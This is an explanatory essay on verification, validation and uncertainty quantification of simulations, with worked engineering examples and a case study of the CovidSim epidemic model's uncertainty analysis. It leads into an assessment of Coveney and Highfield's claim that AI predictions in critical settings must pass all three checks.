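# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of machine-learning models: when AI predictions can be acted on

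## Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification in engineering simulation

Engineers use computer simulations to predict what they cannot test cheaply or safely, such as how hot an engine part will run or how far a pollutant will travel underground. They developed verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to help people decide whether to act on these predictions. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks whether the equations fit reality closely enough for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) estimates how far the prediction may still be from the truth.

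People can trust a simulation too much or too little. Pathmanathan and Gray (2013), in *Ensuring reliability of safety-critical clinical applications of computational cardiac models*, cite the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as an example of both. On the usual account, engineers relied on some incorrect model predictions and failed to act on others because they were unsure how far to trust them. NASA later wrote a standard for assessing its models.

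The computational scientist Peter Coveney and the science writer Roger Highfield argue that AI predictions in critical settings such as patient care are "actionable" if and only if they pass the same three checks of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. An actionable prediction is reliable enough, within a stated uncertainty, to base a consequential decision on. Ten cases, including an epidemic simulation, a hospital alarm and a breast-screening trial, test that claim.

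### Reality, equations and program

The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) is the usual reference for the definitions. It distinguishes three things that people confuse when they talk about "the model". The first is the physical system. The second is the mathematical model, a set of equations that describes the system under simplifying assumptions. The third is the computational model, the program that solves those equations approximately, typically by dividing space into a grid of cells and time into short steps.

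Verification checks how accurately the program solves the model's equations. Validation checks how well the model represents the real world for, in the committee's definition, "the intended uses of the model". UQ, the broadest of the three, should account for every source of uncertainty in the predicted quantity and determine how much each contributes. *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives nearly the same definitions and warns that systems engineers use "verification" and "validation" to mean something else.

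Pathmanathan and Gray, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, define uncertainty quantification (UQ) more narrowly, as working out how uncertain inputs affect the result. By their definition, a UQ study can be complete even if it leaves out the possibility that the equations are wrong.

The checks also depend on each other. If the program's numerical error is unknown, a good match with an experiment may come from numerical and modeling errors that happen to cancel.

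### Verification: three grids

Suppose an engineer simulates a water-cooled metal bracket in an engine to find its peak temperature. The program divides the bracket and the coolant around it into a grid. Three runs, each with half the grid spacing of the one before, give peak temperatures of 104.0, 101.0 and 100.25 degrees Celsius.

Before interpreting a simulation's results, an engineer needs some assurance that the program contains no mistakes. Code verification looks for mistakes by testing the program on problems with known answers. Few realistic equations have known answers, so programmers often manufacture a problem by choosing the answer first. For the equation u″ = s(x), a programmer might choose u = sin x and substitute it into the equation to get s = −sin x. Given that s and matching boundary values, the program should return sin x, with an error that shrinks at the rate theory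 predicts as the grid gets finer. Comparing two programs is a weaker test because both may be wrong, and the National Research Council committee does not count it as verification. The committee also accepts that no number of passed tests can prove a typical complex code free of errors.

Solution verification is the estimate of numerical error in the particular run that matters. For a well-behaved method the error is roughly C·hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. If the true solution of the equations is f₀, a run at spacing h gives f₀ + C·hᵖ. Halving the spacing therefore divides the error by 2ᵖ, and it divides the gap between successive answers by 2ᵖ as well. The bracket's gaps are 3.0 and 0.75, so

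p = ln(3.0 / 0.75) / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2.

The same algebra gives the error remaining on the finest grid as 0.75 / (2² − 1) = 0.25. Subtracting this error gives an estimate of the answer at zero spacing, 100.25 − 0.25 = 100.0. Engineers call this step Richardson extrapolation.

An observed order of 2 is reassuring if the program uses a second-order method, since the runs then behave as the theory requires. Real cases rarely match the theory so closely. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, an NPARC Alliance tutorial on NASA's website, finds an order of 1.79 for the airflow in an engine inlet, where theory gives 2, and lists uneven grids and shock waves among the likely causes. The tutorial also recommends multiplying the error estimate by a safety factor, 1.25 when three grids are available, which would raise the bracket's 0.25 degrees to about 0.31.

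These are estimates and carry no guarantee. According to the National Research Council committee, mathematicians can put tight bounds on numerical error for one class of fairly simple equations, such as those for steady heat conduction in a solid, but lack comparable bounds for nonlinear problems or for several physical processes that interact. The three runs converge on 100 degrees because that is the solution to the equations, but a real bracket may be at a different temperature.

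### Validation: one measurement

The engineer now builds the bracket, runs the engine at its rated power and measures 97 degrees. The measurement has a standard uncertainty of 1 degree, which is an estimate of the standard deviation of its error.

ASME has a standard, V&V 20, for making this comparison in fluid flow and heat transfer, and Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, explains its logic; Hugh Coleman chaired the committee that drafted it. The comparison error is the simulated value minus the measured one:

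E = S − D = 100.25 − 97 = 3.25.

Four separate errors feed into that difference. The equations may be wrong, the inputs may be wrong, the numerical solution is slightly off, and so is the thermometer. The engineer wants to isolate the error of the equations, and has only uncertainties for the rest: 0.25 for the numerical solution, 1.5 for the inputs and 1 for the measurement. If those are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

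u = √(0.25² + 1.5² + 1²) = √3.3125 ≈ 1.82.

Coleman's rule is that the model error is probably about E if E is much larger than u, and probably too small to distinguish from the other errors if E is no larger than u. The bracket falls between these cases, since 3.25 is about 1.8 times 1.82. If the combined errors follow a bell curve, doubling u gives an interval with roughly 95 percent confidence, 3.25 ± 3.64. The equations may therefore put the peak temperature anywhere from 0.4 degrees too low to 6.9 degrees too high.

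The model therefore probably overpredicts temperature by about three degrees, although the data do not quite rule out zero model error. A finer grid would not resolve this uncertainty, because numerical error contributes almost nothing to u. Better knowledge of the inputs would reduce u the most.

The calculation treats the 0.25 as a random uncertainty, although it is an estimated error with a known sign. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2026), a worked example about a projectile, does the same and describes the practice as typical but not strictly correct. Subtracting the error first makes little difference for the bracket, since E becomes 3.0 and the interval barely changes.

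A more serious problem is that poor data make it easier for simulation and experiment to appear to agree. If the thermometer had been good only to 5 degrees, u would have been 5.2, larger than E, and a careless reader would have concluded that the two agree. Yet the interval for the model error would then run from about −7 to +14 degrees, so the engineer would know less about a model that was no better.

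Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that validation in the standard's sense yields an estimate of the model's error at the tested point, not a pass/fail verdict. Whether an error of that size is tolerable depends on what the engineer means to do.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the 1.5 degrees of input uncertainty comes mainly from two inputs, the flow of cooling water and the thermal conductivity of the alloy. The flow has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. In test runs of the program, a 1 percent change in flow shifts the peak temperature by 0.6 degrees, so the flow contributes 1.2 degrees. The conductivity has an uncertainty of 3 percent and shifts the peak by 0.3 degrees per percent, so it contributes 0.9 degrees. Combining the two as before gives √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5 degrees.

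That shortcut works when the output changes almost linearly with the inputs. Otherwise engineers use Monte Carlo sampling. They describe each input by a probability distribution, draw thousands of random combinations, run the program on each and look at the spread of the results. In ASME's projectile example, the air density is uncertain by 5 percent, the drag coefficient by 10 percent, and the launch speed and angle by 1 percent each. Ten thousand simulated flights give a mean range of 86.6 meters with a standard deviation of 5.9 meters. A plot of the samples shows that the drag coefficient matters most. Ranking inputs in this way is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. Ten thousand runs are impractical when each takes a day, and random samples seldom include rare but disastrous outcomes.

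The propagation is mechanical. Describing the inputs is the harder part, and ASME's slides call the justification of input uncertainties one of the most important considerations in UQ. Some ranges come from measurements, others from a supplier's specification or from an expert's opinion. Pathmanathan and Gray give a discouraging example from simulations of the heart. A detailed model of a single heart cell can have hundreds of parameters. Modelers obtained most of them by adjusting the model until it matched laboratory recordings, usually with no record of the uncertainty. When researchers traced the ancestry of two major cell models, they found parameters that went back to experiments on a wide range of species and at different temperatures. (Engineers usually call such adjustment calibration. "Parameter fitting" is the clearer name, because forecasters call probabilities calibrated when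 they match observed frequencies.)

The bracket's two inputs also have different kinds of uncertainty. The water flow varies between runs because the pump's output varies. This is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world, and more data of the same kind will describe it better but not remove it. The alloy's conductivity has one definite value, which the engineer does not know exactly. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and a laboratory could quickly reduce it by measuring the alloy.

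The two kinds of uncertainty go into the same formula, but they should be kept separate because they affect groups of systems differently. The National Research Council gives the example of a stockpile in which every weapon has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the cause is random manufacturing defects, any two weapons have a 1 percent chance of both failing, and a large stockpile will almost certainly contain plenty that work. If the cause is a 10 percent chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either all the weapons work or none do, and any two have a 10 percent chance of both failing. The same applies to a thousand engines with the bracket in them. The pumps vary independently, but if the conductivity is lower than the engineer thought, every bracket made from that alloy runs hot.

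### Good enough for what

To make a decision from the numbers above, the engineer also needs a quantity of interest, which is the output the decision depends on, and a context of use, which is the specific question and conditions the output will be used for.

The quantity of interest has to be specified first, and each quantity needs its own error estimate, because a model can be accurate for one output and poor for another. The National Research Council committee gives the example of a loaded structure whose maximum stress may be far more uncertain than its average stress. Similarly, the bracket's peak temperature depends on fine detail near one hot spot, so a grid that gives the average temperature to a tenth of a degree may miss the peak by several degrees.

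The acceptable error depends on the context of use. Suppose the alloy weakens at 120 degrees and the engine will run at rated power. A model that predicts temperatures a few degrees too high is usable here because it errs on the safe side. The same model, with the same validation result, is inadequate if the engineer wants to trim the water flow until the bracket is within 2 degrees of a target.

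In ASME's projectile example, ten test launches averaged 80.3 meters, 6.35 meters less than the model predicted. The hypothetical user needs predictions accurate to within 7 meters. The combined numerical, input and measurement uncertainty is 6.8 meters, which would just meet that requirement, but adding the overprediction brings the total to about 13 meters. The slides conclude that the uncertainty must be reduced, starting with the drag coefficient, and set targets for the input and numerical parts. Meeting those targets would still leave a total of about 10 meters if the overprediction stayed the same, and the slides also call for re-examining it.

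The US nuclear weapons program may be the highest-stakes user of this reasoning. Since a moratorium on test explosions began in 1992, the weapons laboratories have had to judge each year whether the stockpile would work, using simulations, non-nuclear experiments and records of old tests. According to a National Research Council committee, they summarize the result as a ratio of margin to uncertainty, where the margin is the distance between the expected performance and the threshold for acceptable performance. A large ratio justifies confidence. When it falls toward 1, the laboratories must either widen the margin or reduce the uncertainty. For the bracket at rated power, a margin of about 20 degrees and an uncertainty of 3.6 degrees give a ratio above 5. The committee insists that the method can't be applied mechanically and that experienced designers have to interpret the results. It also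 holds that the effort spent on checking should match the importance of the decision, an idea that drug and device regulators have since built into their rules.

### Beyond the tested conditions

The engineer measured the bracket at rated power. If that were the only condition of interest, the measurement would make the simulation nearly unnecessary. People build simulations for cases they have not measured, and the validation result is much weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate in those cases.

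Suppose the program predicts 115 degrees at full power, 5 below the limit. The earlier prediction was about three degrees too hot, but subtracting three degrees here to get 112 may not be valid, because at full power the water may begin to boil against the metal. If the equations leave out boiling, the error could be of any size and either sign. V&V 20, as Coleman presents it, covers only the conditions of the actual experiment.

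The National Research Council committee makes the same point with an example in which experimenters have a 60-meter tower and want to know how long a bowling ball would take to fall 100 meters. They time drops from heights of 10 to 50 meters, use the times to fit the strength of gravity, treated as unknown, and then predict the fall time from 60 meters. The measured time agrees well with the prediction. Even so, the committee writes that confidence in the 100-meter prediction "remains hard to quantify in any formal manner".

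The National Research Council committee then asks whether the model can predict the drop time of a softball, given drop times for a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other balls, so the prediction looks like interpolation between tested cases. But the softball has a different surface, and surface affects drag. One could add smoothness to the list of properties, then humidity, wind, spin and elasticity, but each added property makes the tested cases sparser, until practically any new case lies outside the region they enclose. The committee concludes that mathematics alone cannot settle whether past tests are relevant to a new case, so someone who understands the physics has to judge.

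Engineers can choose validation tests that suit the model's intended use. ASME gives the example of a city traffic model, which planners should validate on rush-hour data if they mean to use it to decide on new roads. Even plentiful data from a quiet Sunday morning would provide very little evidence that the model is reliable for that purpose.

### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

Some critics reject the terms "verification" and "validation" altogether. Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of an open natural system, if that means establishing that the model is true. Modelers of a groundwater basin, for example, never know all its inputs, and they infer the properties of miles of rock from a few boreholes. Agreement with observations does not prove the model true, because different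 equations might have produced the same output, and two errors in a model can offset each other. On this view, a successful prediction can only partially support a model, and calling the model "validated" misleads the public about what the modelers have achieved.

Engineers mostly accept the argument but deny that it applies to their work. Pathmanathan and Gray write that the goal should never be to declare a model validated; at best it can be credible in precisely defined contexts of use. The National Research Council committee says that verification and validation "are not yes/no questions" and treats both as measurements of a difference. It also cites with approval a warning from Oreskes and her co-authors that people attach the everyday meanings of the two words to the technical terms. The bracket example fits this reply, since nobody claimed that the model's equations were true, only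 that its predictions were probably about three degrees off in one test and that this error did not matter for one purpose.

The reply that validation is a matter of degree weakens as the prediction moves away from anything people can observe. One of the committee's case studies concerns Yucca Flat in Nevada, the site of 659 underground nuclear tests. Modelers there want to know how much more water will flow from the site into a deep aquifer over the next 1,000 years. They can compare the model with water levels in wells but not with the flow they want to predict, so any judgment of how valid the model is for this purpose rests on an argument that the wells are a good guide to the aquifer. This is close to the situation that Oreskes and her co-authors described, and treating validation as a matter of degree does not make that argument easier to check.

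### Equations derived and relations fitted

These practices developed around models based on physical laws. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) describes traditional simulation as deductive, because modelers derive equations from principles such as the conservation of energy. It describes machine learning as inductive, because machine learning extracts relations from data, and those relations need not be causal.

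The most common kind of machine-learning model is the neural network, a long formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and an offset, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. The results go to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random, so the outputs are effectively random too.

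Training means adjusting the weights to fit examples. The developer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs miss. A common choice is the mean squared error,

L(w) = (1/N) Σ (f(xᵢ; w) − yᵢ)²,

where the xᵢ are the N example inputs, the yᵢ are the correct answers and f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output with weights w. The training program works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this many thousands of times. In an example that Jakeman and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a network to turn the thickness of an ice sheet and the friction beneath it into the speed at which the ice flows. Their training data came from a conventional simulation, so the network is a surrogate, a fast model that imitates a slow one.

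The contrast can be exaggerated, since simulations also contain fitted parameters, such as the drag coefficient of a softball, and a heart-cell model may have hundreds. But unlike most weights in a network, the conductivity of the bracket's alloy is a physical property that a laboratory can measure separately, with an uncertainty attached to the measurement.

A network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly, including noise and accidental patterns, so a low training loss is poor evidence of how it will perform on new cases. Developers therefore set aside two portions of the data. They use the first, called the validation set, to choose settings such as the number of layers, although this tuning is not validation in the engineer's sense. They leave the second, the test set, untouched until the network is finished. If the network gets 900 of 1,000 test cases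 right, its estimated accuracy is 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 1 percentage point. This estimate requires that the test cases be a random sample of the cases the network will be used on, and that nobody adjust the network after seeing the result, because that would make the test set another tuning set.

Any model can be tested on withheld data. The National Research Council committee recommends such tests for simulations, and the 60-meter drop was one. When outcomes arrive daily, forecast errors can be measured directly. The committee did this for two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Using today's temperature as the forecast came within 14 degrees Fahrenheit nine times in ten, while the National Weather Service forecast came within 6 degrees equally often.

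But the bowling ball test was harder than the usual test in machine learning, because the experimenters fitted their model to drops of up to 50 meters and then tested it at 60, outside the range of the data. A developer who shuffles all the available records and sets a fifth of them aside gets a test set that resembles the training set. A good score on it doesn't show how the model will perform under distribution shift, when the data it is used on differ from the data used to build it. For example, a network trained and tested on scans from one hospital may do worse at another with different machines and patients. Developers can check for this through external validation, which tests the finished model on data from places or times that played no part in building it.

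## CovidSim, an epidemic simulation with 940 parameters

CovidSim simulates an epidemic across a whole country, person by person. Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted it from a model of pandemic influenza, and the British government had CovidSim's projections when it moved toward lockdown in March 2020. Eleven months later, a team led by Coveney published the first systematic analysis of how uncertain those projections were.

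### A simulated country

CovidSim divides a map of Great Britain into squares one kilometer across, fills them with simulated people to match census data, and gives each person a household and a school, university or workplace. Ferguson (2023) described this design to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*.

The program then steps forward in time. An infected person may pass the virus on at home, at school or work, or to someone met at random, and the program determines randomly which contacts lead to infection. Some infected people need a hospital bed, some of those need intensive care, and some die, with odds that rise steeply with age. The program represents a policy as a change in contact rates. For example, social distancing by the whole population cuts contacts outside home, school and work by 75 percent and contacts at work by 25 percent, but raises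 contacts at home by 25 percent.

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) compared policies on this basis. They assumed that 0.9 percent of infected people would die and that each case would infect 2.4 others on average when nobody is immune (the basic reproduction number, R₀). With no controls and no change in behavior, about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain. Isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s for a few months would halve the deaths, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The third option, suppression, combined isolation and quarantine with school closures and distancing by everyone. The government would switch the closures and distancing on and off as weekly new intensive care cases crossed set thresholds. With the lowest thresholds, they projected 8,700 deaths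 over two years.

### March 2020

The report appeared on 16 March and concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". The government introduced advisory restrictions that day and a mandatory lockdown from 23 March, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

It is hard to say how much the model contributed to the decisions to lock down. The University of Amsterdam (2020) wrote that it helped convince British and American politicians to do so, while Ferguson's group wrote only that the results had informed policymaking. Other evidence also favoured lockdown. Until mid-March, the British plan was to produce a manageable wave with measures short of lockdown. The BBC reports that Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been wrong to think they could do this. *Effect of school closures on mortality from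 coronavirus disease 2019* (Rice, Wynne and colleagues, 2020) points out that Ferguson's group did not model the lockdown that followed.

Ferguson distinguishes forecasts, which estimate what will happen over the next few weeks, from scenarios, which estimate what would happen under assumed conditions. The report's figures are scenarios, and real policies rarely match the modeled ones. A government choosing between scenarios still has to trust the model's estimate of what each policy would do.

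The report did contain a simple sensitivity check. As R₀ rose from 2.0 to 2.6, projected deaths without controls rose from 410,000 to 550,000, and peak demand for intensive-care beds rose from 130,000 to 230,000, against a capacity of about 5,000. Even a threefold error in the bed numbers would not have changed the conclusion that hospitals would be overwhelmed. Projected deaths under the four-part suppression policy were far less stable, ranging from 5,600 to 48,000 depending on R₀ and on how early the government acted. The model therefore gave much better support for choosing suppression than for any particular estimate of deaths under it.

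### Could anyone rerun the program?

Imperial did not release its code with the report. Ferguson describes the original as "relatively monolithic" C code. Microsoft and the software-hosting company GitHub helped his group reorganize it before publication in April 2020. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reported that software engineers had called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess". But Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes the game programmer John Carmack, who helped clean up the code, as saying that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that were not in use.

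Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the public version and issued a certificate of reproducibility in May 2020. Most of his results differed from the March figures by less than 5 percent. He averaged ten runs where the report had used one, and the population files had changed slightly. Rice and colleagues in Edinburgh also reproduced the main results with the public version. Coveney's team ran the original closed code. They matched the report exactly on a cloud computing service but could not get the same results on a Linux machine. They did not pursue the discrepancy because Imperial no longer supported that version.

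The reruns establish whether the published numbers came from the model. They do not verify the model, because a program with a mistake will repeat it on every run. The University of Cambridge noted that Eglen did not review the epidemiology either. Ferguson concedes that formal verification is rarely feasible except for the simplest epidemic models, and describes weaker tests that his group used. One is to switch off the households, schools and workplaces, after which CovidSim should behave like a much simpler model that epidemiologists understand well. Of these tests, this is the closest to the known-answer tests that engineers use.

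Rice and colleagues also showed how rerunning a model can distinguish a bug from a consequence of the model's assumptions. In one of the report's tables, at an R₀ of 2.4, isolation, quarantine and distancing of the over-70s cut total deaths by about half, but when school and university closures were added, deaths fell by only about 30 percent. The Edinburgh group reproduced this odd result and found that closures postponed infections among the young, so more people were still infectious when the protection of the over-70s ended. The result therefore came from the model's assumptions, including temporary measures and no vaccine, not from a programming error.

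### Passing uncertainty through a model

A program without bugs still passes on the uncertainty in its inputs. Forward propagation, the method behind the 10,000 simulated flights in the projectile example, measures how much. Coveney's team, with Wouter Edeling as first author, wrote CovidSim's prediction as

q = q(ξ, M, S),

where ξ stands for the input parameters, M for the structure of the model and S for the scenario, which includes the policy and R₀. They varied ξ and held M and S fixed.

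The next step is to find out which inputs cause the spread. Changing one input at a time is simple but misses interactions, so the team used Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the output. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[q | ξᵢ]) / Var(q).

E[q | ξᵢ] is the average output when input i is held at one value and all the others vary. The numerator measures how much that average changes with the value of input i.

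Suppose an infected person meets either 1 or 3 new people a day and is infectious for either 4 or 6 days, with all four combinations equally likely. The number of people exposed is the product of these two numbers: 4, 6, 12 or 18. The mean is 10 and the variance is (36 + 16 + 4 + 64)/4 = 30.

With contacts fixed at 1 a day, the average exposure is 5, and with 3 a day it is 15. Those averages have a variance of 25, so the index for contacts is 25/30, or 0.83. Fixing the duration instead gives averages of 8 and 12, a variance of 4 and an index of 0.13. The remaining 0.03 comes from the interaction between contacts and duration, because an extra infectious day adds more exposure for someone who meets more people.

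*Identifiability of the spatial SEIR-HCD model of COVID-19 propagation* (2024) interprets an input's index as the share of the variance that one could expect to remove by fixing that input. In the example, learning the number of daily contacts would cut the variance from 30 to 5 on average, while learning the duration would leave it at 26, so a researcher who can fund only one study should measure daily contacts.

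### From 940 parameters to 19

CovidSim is difficult to analyse because its inputs can be combined in so many ways. If an analyst tries three values of each input, covering every combination needs 9 runs for two inputs, about 59,000 for ten, and more than a billion for 19.

Coveney's team first used judgment to discard inputs. Many of the 940, such as settings for vaccines that did not yet exist, had no role in the chosen scenarios. With advice from the Imperial group, the team picked 60 to vary and grouped them into inputs about interventions, the disease and geography. The team gave each input a uniform distribution, which treats every value between two limits as equally likely, and based the limits on data or expert opinion.

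The team then ran an exploratory study of each group using adaptive sampling. The method starts with every input at a single central value. It then runs the simulation at further values of each input and compares the results with the predictions of a surrogate, here a polynomial fitted to the earlier runs. A large prediction error means that the input affects the output in a way the earlier runs did not capture. The method therefore keeps the added values that gave the largest error and repeats the process, later trying combinations of the inputs it has already refined. Inputs that make little difference stay at their central values and need very few runs.

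The final study included the nineteen inputs that had been refined at least once, and took 3,000 runs per scenario on a supercomputer in Poznań. By comparison, *VECMAtk* (2020), a paper on the software toolkit that the team used, describes a non-adaptive study that needed 15,121 runs to cover six inputs of a smaller Covid model.

The saving depends on most inputs being unimportant. But an input that matters only in combination with another may look unimportant on its own, so the method may never try the combination.

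### How far the predictions spread

The team studied two suppression scenarios that used all four measures. The stricter one had an R₀ of 2.4, and its closures and distancing began when new intensive care cases reached 60 a week and ended when they fell to 15. The looser one had an R₀ of 2.6 and thresholds of 400 and 300.

For the stricter scenario, the March report had projected 8,700 deaths, and the updated program gave 9,500 with the same settings. The team's average was nearly double that. The report's figure was at about the lower edge of the 68 percent interval, so most of the distribution lay above it, with a small chance of a toll five or six times higher. In the looser scenario, a single run with the default inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but with other reasonable inputs the same policy could produce that many in under 200 days.

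To summarize the effect, the team divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean and averaged the results. The figure was 0.195 for the inputs. For the predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the stricter scenario and 0.39 in the looser one, so the program amplified relative uncertainty by factors of about 3.1 and 2.0. (The paper's "300%" means a factor of three.)

Those factors compare the relative spread of the output with that of the average single input, but 19 inputs were varying at once. Multiplying 19 independent numbers, each with a relative spread of 0.195, would give a factor of about 5. A factor of three is therefore no evidence that CovidSim is unusually unstable, though it does show that moderate uncertainty about many inputs adds up to serious uncertainty about the death toll.

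Three inputs contributed most to the variance in deaths: the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious; the delay before a case starts to isolate; and the effectiveness of social distancing, expressed as the contact rate that remains under it. Their first-order indices together accounted for roughly 50 percent of the variance in the stricter scenario and 67 percent in the looser one. All 19 first-order indices summed to a little under 80 percent and roughly 90 percent respectively, and interactions between inputs made up the rest.

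Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) attributes half the variation to three of the 940 parameters. More exactly, it came from three of the 19 that varied in the final study. R₀ and the intensive care thresholds stayed fixed within each scenario, so the ranking doesn't measure their influence, but the large gap between the two scenarios suggests that they mattered a great deal.

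### Against the recorded deaths

The team then compared both distributions with the recorded UK death toll, and neither matched it well. The stricter scenario clearly underestimated deaths. The looser one did better, but the simulated epidemic took off too slowly in both.

This was a demanding comparison, since the government had followed neither scenario, and the team acknowledged that Ferguson's group never claimed that their settings would match the coming months. Still, the 95 percent interval could mislead a reader who took it to cover every source of error, because it covered only 19 inputs, under one policy, one R₀ and one set of assumptions about how people mix. *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, a study of another person-by-person model, points out that varying the inputs cannot reveal errors in a model's structure. Finding those errors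 takes independent observations or other models.

Rice and colleagues at Edinburgh found that CovidSim could track the deaths if R₀ was between about 3.0 and 3.5 and the epidemic had started earlier than the March report assumed. The report's highest value for R₀ was 2.6, based on early data from Wuhan, so the most likely source of the error was R₀, which the later uncertainty analysis held fixed. But the group fitted the model after the event. They timed the start of every run so that it produced about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and they accepted that changes to other settings might have matched the data too. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* explains that such fits are weak evidence for this kind of model because a few series of cases, admissions and deaths cannot determine the values of hundreds of parameters.

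### What to measure next

The list of influential inputs may be the most useful result of the analysis, because each input corresponds to something in the real world, unlike a single weight in a neural network, which generally does not. Researchers can estimate the latent period by studying infected people and their contacts, learn how soon people isolate by asking them, and use contact surveys to measure how much distancing has reduced mixing. Each result would narrow the range of an input and therefore the range of predicted deaths.

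Medical Xpress adds that the latent period is set by biology, whereas governments can influence the other two. If a health department learns that the delay before isolation strongly affects the number of deaths, it can pay for faster tests as well as better surveys. The latent period had the most influence in the first weeks of the simulated epidemic, and that influence fell quickly, so studying it would have been most useful at the very start, when hardly anyone had data.

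As the pandemic went on, Ferguson's group fed new measurements mainly into a simpler model, SirCovid, which tracks groups of people instead of individuals. They began building it in February 2020 because CovidSim was too slow to refit repeatedly to incoming data. By the end of that year they were refitting SirCovid every week to deaths, hospital admissions, infection surveys and antibody tests.

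## The argument that AI predictions need all three checks

The analysis of CovidSim showed researchers what to measure next. Coveney and Highfield (2026) argue in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* that nobody can get comparable guidance from a neural network. This difference is central to their case that AI predictions must pass all three VVUQ checks before anyone relies on them in a critical setting.

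### From meaningless weights to unusable predictions

*Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026) reports that a physics-based model typically has about five parameters, though some have several hundred and the largest a few thousand. Neural networks often have between hundreds of thousands and trillions of weights. Unlike a simulation's inputs, an individual weight is not an estimate of anything in the world.

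This matters when a prediction is too uncertain to use. The engineer with the metal bracket could trace part of the uncertainty to the alloy's conductivity and have a laboratory measure a sample. A developer who traced a network's uncertainty to particular weights would not know how to adjust them, because no laboratory can measure them and no theory gives their correct values. Coveney and Highfield conclude that modelers can learn from VVUQ how to improve a simulation but not how to improve a network.

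Developers usually respond by collecting more data, which Coveney and Highfield call neither necessary nor sufficient. Known physical laws can sometimes replace data, and more data from the same source does little to improve predictions for cases unlike any in that source. Large datasets also contain many meaningless correlations, as the mathematicians Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo have shown. For example, a table of 1,000 unrelated variables has 499,500 pairs, and a test with a false positive rate of one in a thousand will wrongly flag about 500 of them as correlated.

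The point about correlations mainly concerns datasets that gain variables, so it is weaker than it looks. Chance correlations shrink when a dataset gains records instead. Between two unrelated variables, they are typically around 0.1 with 100 records and 0.01 with 10,000. Many chance patterns also vanish when developers test the network on withheld cases. Correlations are more dangerous when they hold throughout the available data for some incidental reason, such as a hospital using one scanner mainly for its sickest patients. More records from that hospital will not expose the problem, whereas records from another hospital may. Coveney and Highfield are therefore right about more data of the same kind, but their argument does not count against data that developers choose to fill a known gap.

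Developers already estimate uncertainty with methods such as dropout and Bayesian neural networks. In the last step of their argument, Coveney and Highfield call these methods ad hoc and say that they typically underestimate the true uncertainty, but cite no measurements. At least one set of tests found the opposite. Jantre, Urban and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Active Subspaces for Effective and Scalable Uncertainty Quantification*, tried Bayesian networks on five standard datasets. The 95 percent intervals contained between 98 and 100 percent of the test cases, so they were somewhat too wide. Those test cases resembled the training data, however, and the methods may do worse on cases that don't.

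If every step of the argument holds, the user of a network has a plausible answer but no mechanism to check it against, no trustworthy error bar and no way to repair the model. That may be tolerable when little depends on the answer, but Coveney and Highfield hold that a prediction on which a patient's treatment depends is actionable if and only if it passes VVUQ.

### Two claims in one

"Only if" means that nobody should act on a prediction that has missed one of the checks. A counterexample would be a prediction that missed a check but that people still had good reason to rely on. That reason might be a long record of successful use, or a trial that compared patients treated with and without the tool. A single good outcome would not be enough, since a guess can turn out right.

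"If" means that passing the checks is enough. A counterexample would be a prediction that passed all three and was still a poor basis for action.

The wording can make the first claim look stronger than it is. Coveney and Highfield explain "actionable" partly as being reliable within a specified uncertainty bound. A prediction with no stated uncertainty can't meet that description, so the "only if" is partly true by definition. The claim is empirical only if "actionable" means good enough to base a decision on, whatever the evidence for that is.

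Some engineers prefer a sliding scale. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) calls for a hierarchy of evidence, in which exploratory research and preliminary design can tolerate more uncertainty and less formal verification than other uses. This doesn't contradict Coveney and Highfield, who limit their claim to critical circumstances. But their "if and only if" requires a point at which all three checks become compulsory, which a sliding scale lacks.

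The "if" claim has a different problem. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting what will happen from estimating what would happen if someone acted differently. Suppose a hospital gives a drug to its 100 sickest patients, of whom 40 die, and withholds it from 100 milder cases, of whom 10 die. A model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will predict a 40 percent risk of death with it and 10 percent without it. Those predictions will be accurate at any hospital with similar patients and prescribing habits. But if the drug works, a doctor who withholds it because of those predictions could raise deaths among the sickest patients from 40 to, say, 60.

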